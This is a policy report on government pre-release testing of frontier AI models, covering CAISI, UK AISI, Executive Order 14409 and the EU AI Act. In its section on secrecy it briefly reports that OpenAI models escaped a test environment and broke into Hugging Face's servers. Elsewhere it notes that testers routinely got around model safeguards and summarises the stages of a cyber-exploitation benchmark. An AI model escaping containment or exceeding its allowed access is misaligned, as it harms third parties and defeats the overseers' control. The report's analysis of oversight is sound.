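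Testers working under these voluntary agreements got custom versions of the models and attention from the engineers who built them, whereas a company ordered to provide access might well have supplied little beyond the model. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and nearly all the examples concern weaknesses in safeguards or products, which a developer wants to fix anyway. They reveal much less about how well the models could attack someone else without safeguards, which is what a government most needs to know about offensive capability.

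### Classified testing and the TRAINS taskforce

The agreements announced in May also allow testing in classified environments, meaning facilities, computers and staff that the government has approved for handling secrets. Questions sent to a developer's ordinary servers may reveal secrets, so an agency can't safely use those servers to ask about the design of a real warhead or to run a test based on a foreign network it is spying on. It could do both in a classified environment. NIST has not said how often classified testing happens, which models CAISI has tested this way or whether any of them ran on the government's own machines.

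CAISI has few weapons experts, so it borrows them from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The members develop tests, assess risks together and attack models to find their weaknesses. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

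The taskforce in turn aims to pass findings to the national security agencies "for use in their mission space", according to the March slides. A developer that signs an agreement with a civilian standards agency may therefore also be informing the NSA. If a model is good at exploiting a certain kind of software, the NSA could use that knowledge for defence or espionage. The public terms contain no limit on this.

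### What "more than 40 evaluations" means

NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. This is good evidence that the agreements are used regularly and that at least some developers let the government test models that the public can't use.

The figure is weak evidence of anything else. NIST published it without a list of the evaluations or their results. The total appears to combine tests done before and after release, and one model may account for several evaluations. A two-day check of one skill may count the same as a month of work on several. It is also unclear whether the total includes CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models. One of these covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST found to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. CAISI could test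 an openly available model like that without any agreement.

The British figure of more than 30 counts models, not evaluations, and dates from seven months earlier, so the two numbers can't show which institute has had better access.

### How the British and American institutes test together

In April 2024, before the American institute had an agreement with any developer, the US and UK governments signed a memorandum with each other. The Commerce Department said the two countries' institutes would develop a common approach to testing and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would share access to models and exchange staff.

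That autumn they carried out their first joint test before a release, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared the model with the same three reference models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best reference model. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and found that the model solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks, compared with 29% for the best reference model.

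These results conflict less than they seem to, because on 40 challenges the difference between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge, 13 solved against 14. The British tasks had the further advantage of being private, so the model's training data was less likely to contain the answers. A government that relied on the American test alone would not have seen the progress in hacking skill that the British test showed. Both institutes found that they could routinely get around the version of the safeguards they tested.

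Each side also decided for itself what to reveal. The published biology results come only from US AISI because UK AISI chose not to release its own. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release but called them preliminary because they had limited time. Soon afterwards, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in biology, cybersecurity and software development (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)).

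The partnership continued after both governments that set it up had left office. A wider technology agreement of September 2025, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, commits the two institutes to improve their understanding of the most advanced models and to exchange staff. It too creates no legal obligations, and either government can end it by giving notice. It doesn't guarantee Britain access to any American model, so AISI still has to arrange access with the developer.

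### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the institutes compared American models with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had put K3 online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The institutes published their joint assessment on the 23rd, a few days before anyone could download the model.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The testers give the model a known flaw, so the benchmark measures how well it exploits vulnerabilities, not how well it finds them. The model must first reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and change memory that should be off limits, and then take control of what the program does next. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run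 any code on the target. The model earns credit for each stage it completes.

The other test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives more exact ExploitBench scores. GLM-5.2 had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

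| | Leading US models (average) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws taken to full code execution | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

The second row shows the clearest gap. Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of the flaws but never produced a complete exploit, while the leading American models produced one about half the time. But if these flaws were a random sample of similar ones, Kimi K3's 41 failures would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with it fully exploiting up to 7% of such flaws.

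Kimi K3 came closer to the leading models on the simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 45%. It completed 17 steps on average, slightly more than the 16 Claude Opus 4.6 completed in AISI's April tests, when only Mythos Preview did better. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access to the network. Three months earlier, AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

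For the comparison, the institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which required the developers' cooperation. With the safeguards on, the American lead would have looked smaller than it was.

Testing Kimi K3 required no special access from its developer, because the model was already available online and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network. Any government with an account and a competent team could have run ExploitBench on it and got a similar score, though it would have needed its own cyber range in place of The Last Ones. It could not have measured how far ahead the American models were.

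The institutes could run only some of their tests through Moonshot's service because of the way the company hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber skill therefore depends on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle, and AISI planned to run its usual tests once they were out. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released them. The release also lets users get around the safeguards, as NIST (2026) pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2. However, running Kimi K3 takes a lot of hardware because it has 2.8 trillion parameters.

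Access to closed models also helps a government prepare for open-weight ones. According to The Decoder, AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. If that gap holds, a government that knows what the best American models can do without safeguards has several months' warning of what anyone may be able to download.

### The government as a customer

Governments also learn about models by buying them. An agency that uses a model every day for months sees how well it works with the agency's own software and problems, how often staff have to correct it and what it costs to run. A short test rarely shows this. But an ordinary customer has no right to see the developer's internal test results or unreleased models, and may only get to use the model with its safeguards on. What the agency learns may also never reach the rest of the government.

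Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how a purchase can go wrong. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract that ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026) recounts this history, though its headline is overstated because the NSA had not confirmed anything. In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off and make the Pentagon's suppliers do the same. It labelled the company a "supply chain risk", in effect a danger to national security.

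Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and parts of the government wanted to use it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that the White House and the company were discussing its use in federal agencies. Three days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources saying the NSA was already using the model. The NSA is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic and was arguing in court that its products threatened national security. In *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), Reuters said it could not immediately verify the story. If the sources were right, America's main cyber-espionage agency had hands-on experience of the model within two weeks of its announcement, regardless of what CAISI's own tests had found.

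The courts have since divided. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude if it dislikes the terms, but it may not order other agencies to cut ties or bar contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. The company had a separate, narrower case before a federal appeals court in Washington (Fortune's *Judge*, 2026). That court's judges split in September, and the majority ruled that the Pentagon had been justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds (Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

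CAISI's agreement with Anthropic survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon. In May, while the two were fighting in court, the Commerce Department described the partnership as ongoing. The United States was better off for having a testing channel separate from its military contracts, because a government that learns about a model only through a contract could lose access to that information in a dispute over how the military may use the model.

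### Joint work on nuclear secrets

In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, also developed a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. They worked together because a developer needs the government's secrets to judge what is dangerous in this field. Anthropic used the classifier on real Claude traffic and said that early data suggested it worked well. The company also planned to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. This arrangement lets the government share its judgement about which conversations matter without publishing the knowledge behind it, and gives officials practical experience of what a frontier model can offer someone interested in nuclear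 weapons. However, the evidence that the classifier works comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check it because a realistic set of test questions would itself be sensitive.

The method would be harder to apply to cyberattacks. Students and power-plant engineers seldom need to know how to build a bomb, so a nuclear filter can be strict without blocking many legitimate users. An equally strict filter on exploits would also block the engineers who fix security flaws.

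## What does the United States' 2026 pre-release review involve?

The public terms of CAISI's agreements don't specify how long officials get with a new model or who decides that a model needs special handling. President Trump addressed both questions in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. It has the NSA's director decide which models need special handling and invites developers to give the government early access to them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Congress didn't vote on this one, and the order can't by itself force a company to hand over a model.

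### What the order sets up

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security 60 days to build the review. The Pentagon acts through the NSA, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The three departments had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although CAISI already had testing agreements with the main developers.

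The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at cyberattacks. They also had to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the government would have to learn about it through CAISI's agreements instead.

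The NSA's director decides which models are above the threshold after consulting the national cyber director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer is not guaranteed to learn why the director designated its model, and the order provides no way to appeal.

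Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". That release may come long before the public one, although news reports usually describe the period as the 30 days before public release. For example, if a developer gives the government the full 30 days and then lets trusted partners use the model for 60 days before putting it on sale, officials will first see it 90 days before the public. Many of Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it, and under the order's sequence officials could have had access up to 30 days before those partners.

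The order sets a maximum of 30 calendar days and no minimum. That maximum is about 21 working days, close to the 20 business days that Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommend for their lowest level of access.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, to protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking. Anthropic, by contrast, had announced Project Glasswing and its partners as its own programme. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no rule for settling disagreements between the developer and the government. Under a separate provision, CISA is to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

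The order's section on the review ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops an agency from using the section as its authority for a licence, but the order's closing provisions preserve the powers that agencies have under other laws. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* therefore overstates the clause when it describes it as an explicit prohibition. The closing provisions also state that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for violating the clause.

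### The draft that allowed 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours before the ceremony. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry had pushed for 14 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. His adviser David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the later version's shorter period "a game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases.

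BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only one other notable change: the agencies now consult NIST through the Commerce Secretary instead of directly. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the signed order a "minor win" for the tech industry. He thought that Sacks might have prevailed on timing but had lost the broader dispute, and that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

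The government learns less in the shorter period because testers have less time to build new tests and repair broken ones. A permanent benchmark reduces this loss, since the NSA can have its tests ready before the model arrives. The 30-day review avoids delay only if it can run alongside the company's own final checks.

### GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has to find and confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and help get patches to users. It also "deconflicts" scanning, which means it stops several teams from searching the same program and sending its maintainers duplicate reports. By May the Glasswing partners were finding flaws faster than anyone could check,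 report and patch them, so a body that sorts reports could be more useful than another that searches for flaws.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July, 12 days late. *Complaint* (2026), which the American non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit, gives the most detailed account of the clearinghouse's legal position. The White House said GOLD EAGLE was already receiving reports of flaws from several industries, but it didn't say which companies were participating, on what terms, or which law authorises the programme.

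Companies take a legal risk when they tell the government and one another about security problems. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from some liability, but this protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to end again on 30 September 2026. A senior official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the protection, but only until 11 December, and the House's funding bill contained no extension. The clearinghouse's legal basis is therefore weak, even if every company wants to help.

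### From order to framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the framework on time. The order makes the benchmark secret, and according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) the threshold is classified too. The order doesn't classify the framework, and many observers had expected to read it, but the official said the White House would not "broadcast" a document merely because it was unclassified.

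The next day, White House staff met with companies to explain the document. Most of what the public knows about the document comes from people briefed on those meetings, whose accounts Axios reported in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026).

| | The order | The framework, according to Axios's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
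| Version to submit | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director designates models after consulting others | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge |
| Security | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No names, and no clear answer on whether foreign governments qualify |

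The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The NSA's classified threshold may clarify these terms for companies that officials choose to share it with, but a smaller developer can't tell from the public terms whether its next model would qualify.

The limit on employees' access is ambiguous, and its two readings would place very different burdens on a developer. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took it to mean that the company's own staff would have restricted use of the model during the review. If so, the review would limit internal deployment, which most proposals for overseeing AI neglect. But the order's call for "insider-risk" protection appears in the clause on the government's access to models, so the limit might instead apply to federal employees who could leak or steal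 them.

Officials have good reason to want a nearly finished model, because their results will then apply to the version people use. But if the company submits its model late, the government sees nothing while the company's own staff are already using earlier versions, and there is little time to fix a serious problem. A late submission also makes it harder to run the review without delaying the release, which was Sacks's argument for 30 days.

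### Why open-weight models are outside it

The order refers to AI models in general, but the framework excludes open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework also states that nothing in it restricts such models once their developers have released them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies at the briefing they were considering including open-weight models later.

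The administration wants American open-weight models to spread. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted them to become the world's preferred choice. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* gives as reasons that they cost less, help academic research and let organisations use AI without sending sensitive data to the developer. A review of American models alone would do nothing about Chinese ones, which the government can test after release anyway.

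The exclusion has a real drawback for American open-weight models, because testing before release matters more for them than for closed models. If testers find a danger after release, the developer of a closed model can add filters or withdraw it, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have downloaded. Companies that make open-weight models face fewer obstacles before release, but customers may prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could still submit a model for review.

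### Who takes part

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the August briefing, and Nolan reports that those present agreed to the arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that, just before the briefing, these three companies and Meta had not seen the details. Both can be true if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. In June, before the framework existed, the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review as OpenAI and Google did (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*).

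A developer that has agreed to the framework has not necessarily handed over a model under it. Later in August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said that his agency was talking to the leading developers, but he did not name them or say whether any had given it an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating. Protect Democracy believes that new models were already going through the review by September, but this is an allegation in a lawsuit meant to find out.

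The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of December 2026, there is still no sign of a published text or an official list of participants, designated models or trusted partners. There is an order, a finished framework and apparently an agreement with the largest developers, but outsiders can't confirm that any particular model has gone through the review.

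The same companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) later signed a separate pledge with the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 30 September. Its four points cover internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment could give officials better information about how companies control their models, but it isn't a substitute for testing the models.

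### Is the review really voluntary?

A developer can decline to hand over a model, but it can't decline or contest the designation. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, objected to this on the day Trump signed the order, writing that the NSA applies a benchmark the developer can't see.

The order attaches few consequences to the label. A designated model faces no fine, ban or compulsory delay, and its developer may release it the same day. The NSA also needs access to a model to test it, so if a developer refuses all contact before release, the agency will have little evidence for a designation until it can buy access like any other customer, with the safeguards on. A developer can therefore delay the label, though that may be unwise. Customers, insurers and foreign regulators could treat a designation as an official finding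 that the model is dangerous, and the developer would have no way to show that the test was wrong.

The more serious worry is what the government might do to a developer that declines. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, points to the export controls the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models ten days after the order, and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit a release at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor lose its product overnight will find such a request hard to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, similarly called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

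These events show that the government can put pressure on developers, but not that it would punish a company merely for staying out of the review. There is no public example of it doing so. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic's model may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

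Cairncross argues against formal regulation because the technology changes too quickly. He said a rule would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted and would harm the industry in the meantime. He prefers a flexible structure in which companies and officials exchange information and respond to problems as they appear. The pace of change over the past year supports his argument as it applies to technical thresholds, since a score that was among the best in April could be ordinary by autumn. But a right of appeal or a rule against favouring one company doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

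### Should the rules be secret?

There are strong reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to fail them, or to score just below the threshold. Some of the best tests may use flaws that the NSA has not disclosed, or imitate foreign networks that it is trying to break into. Publishing those tests would reveal the flaws and show other states what the agency knows about their systems. A foreign intelligence service would learn from the threshold alone which models American experts consider worth stealing.

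Some of this also applies to the framework, which covers how the government stores unreleased models and guards against insiders, details that would interest a spy. Mitchell reports that the framework's defenders also point out that it is still evolving. Officials can revise a private document in days as they learn how the reviews go, while each change to a public one could bring lobbying and lawsuits. Companies may also describe their plans more openly if competitors can't read the terms for sharing them.

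These reasons justify withholding parts of the framework better than withholding all of it. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, accepts that the government may need to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The government could publish who may apply to be a trusted partner, how it handles disagreements and whether it may use a submitted model for espionage, without revealing test questions or server locations. Every company at the briefing has already heard the framework's terms, so the secrecy mainly affects their smaller competitors, Congress, independent researchers and allied governments.

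Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that secrecy leaves allies guessing how Washington will carry out one of its main AI policies. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but with a secret list of partners, outsiders could not rule it out.

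Critics have tried to get the document through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the legal authority, the participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not the classified tests. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that none of the four had produced a record three weeks later, and that only the national cyber director's office had addressed the substance of the request. That office said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to release the records by the end of the month.

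Protect Democracy's case for urgency draws on an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed investigations about six weeks later. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this kind of failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it. The order gives some reason to doubt that the review does, since it covers how capable a model is at cyberattacks, not whether the model stays within its instructions.

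Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left and right that wants the framework's text published, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country shouldn't accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

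### Did the government stop CAISI from publishing?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal reported that the instruction was to pause publication while agencies implemented the executive order.

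On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he argued that CAISI's published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had used them to warn American businesses about security problems in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and to publish "to the extent possible". He did not object to the NSA's role, and praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise and resources".

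Neither official appears to have answered publicly. But on 23 July CAISI published the assessment of Kimi K3 it had done with Britain's AISI, so any pause was either partial or over within about six weeks. That assessment was of a Chinese model and reported the American models' results mainly as an average, so it doesn't show that CAISI is free to publish a critical review of a particular American model.

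Withholding CAISI's results would hide little from a foreign intelligence service, because AISI publishes results of this kind for American models, including OpenAI's on 1 December. It would do more to prevent American companies and members of Congress from learning their own government's view. Officials might still reasonably want to avoid advertising which American model is best at breaking into computers, especially before defenders have used it to fix their systems. A report might also reveal something about the classified benchmark.

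### The NSA as judge and user

The best argument for the NSA's role is its experience. The agency breaks into well-defended foreign networks and protects some of the most sensitive American ones, so its staff can tell whether a model has found a new way in or used a technique that any competent attacker knows. They can test a model against imitations of real targets, using information that no civilian agency or company has. The NSA also spends much of its time dealing with active defenders, which published benchmarks seldom include.

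The agency also has other interests in the models because of the same work. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August, adding that the agency would use that access. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, running a copy inside the government, or testing classified networks with it. Under a separate national security directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies are to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and avoid depending on one supplier.

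The agency already uses versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One. It is also evaluating how well they find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. So the agency that decides whether a model is dangerous is also a customer that may want it for its dangerous capabilities. It might set the threshold low to see more models, or prefer trusted partners whose software it doesn't need to break into. There is no public evidence that it has done either.

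The order contains some protection against this. The NSA's director has to consult civilian officials before designating a model, the Treasury leads the effort to form the clearinghouse, and the developer helps choose partners. Access to a covered model is also subject to "use" requirements, which could forbid the NSA from using a model under review in its own operations. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because those requirements belong in the unpublished framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has co-sponsored a bill under which a civilian agency would oversee frontier models. She wants a civilian agency because its work would be easier for others to see and question. Such an agency could still ask the NSA to run tests, as CAISI does through the TRAINS taskforce.

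### What happens to a flaw that the government learns about?

If the NSA uses an unreleased model to find an unknown flaw in a common router, it can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who owns one. It can also keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on a foreign ministry, but American users then remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. The United States has a procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

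When an agency learns of a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, it submits the flaw and recommends either telling the manufacturer or restricting the information to the government. Other agencies have five business days to respond. Disagreements are settled by a board with members from about ten departments and agencies, including the Pentagon, the CIA, Commerce, the Treasury and Homeland Security. The members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw, and weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations or law enforcement. If they restrict the information, they review the decision every year. The NSA runs the secretariat.

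The US government has kept some software flaws secret and reported others. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without reporting it, and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. A month later, criminals or spies working for North Korea used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. In January 2020, the NSA publicly took credit for telling Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw that let attackers make malicious software look trustworthy.

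The order doesn't mention the process, and nothing in the charter exempts flaws that an AI model finds. If an NSA analyst discovers one with Mythos, the normal procedure should apply. The position is less clear when the developer supplies the flaw:

- If the developer has already told the software's maker, the charter counts the flaw as publicly known, even if no patch exists. It then falls outside the process, and no board has to consider whether the NSA may exploit it before the patch arrives.
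- If the developer hasn't told the maker and shares the flaw under a confidentiality agreement, the charter allows an exception where an agreement with a private partner limits disclosure. The terms of the unpublished framework may therefore decide what happens.
- If a company shares the flaw through GOLD EAGLE under the 2015 information-sharing act, that law restricts federal use largely to cybersecurity and certain crimes and threats. This appears to rule out using it for espionage, though the government hasn't explained how the clearinghouse applies the limit.

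The process also deals with flaws one at a time. If the NSA learns from a review only that a model is unusually good at breaking into a certain family of routers, the agency has no specific flaw to submit.

AI could also overwhelm the process. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through it, including ten it had first considered in earlier years. Anthropic and its Glasswing partners reported more than ten thousand serious flaws in under two months. A board that weighs each case could review only a fraction of that many, so the agencies would need a default rule for the rest.

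There is a good argument for making disclosure the default. The government's case for keeping a flaw secret depends partly on others not finding it, and if one model found it, the next developer's model probably can too. AISI's earlier estimate was that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. At that pace, anyone with enough computing power could find the flaw well before the board's next annual review.

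## Which laws oblige developers to give governments information?

The European Union can demand documents and even the model itself. California requires developers to report on models they use internally and have never released. New York has passed a law much like California's, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. By contrast, developers can turn down the American review that Executive Order 14409 set up.

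| Law | Who must tell whom | What | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models tell the European Commission | Technical documentation; access to the model; serious incidents (most advanced models only) | On request; incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days; summaries every quarter | $1 million per violation |
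| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers tell an office in the Department of Financial Services | The same, plus registration | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries every quarter | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. *Article 53* requires each developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office and the authorities that each member state has appointed under the Act can ask for this documentation, and must keep it confidential. A country's cyber-defence agency has this right only if the country has made it one of those authorities.

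Developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep this documentation unless the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, name offensive cyber capabilities as a relevant risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 calculations have systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others based on their capabilities. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, sees little doubt that Claude Mythos Preview would qualify.

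The European Commission explains that developers of these models must notify it, without waiting for a request, when they know they are developing one. The EU AI Act gives them two weeks to do so. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against attackers and report serious incidents. The Commission should therefore learn of a powerful model before its release, though the notification alone may reveal little about how well the model can hack.

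The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to the articles on documentation, information requests, evaluations and fines.

### The Model Report

The Act doesn't specify exactly what a developer should tell the AI Office about its evaluations, but a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

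When a signatory puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the report as a detailed account of the model's capabilities and evaluation results. Charnock and colleagues point out that it also covers how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models. According to CMS, signatories must finish assessing and reducing the risks two weeks before release, and may release the model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

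The Model Report is probably the most useful document the Act gives officials about a model's offensive capabilities. But the duty depends on the model being put on the market, so officials may first read the report at about the time customers start using the model. The report also has the usual weaknesses of a company's own test results.

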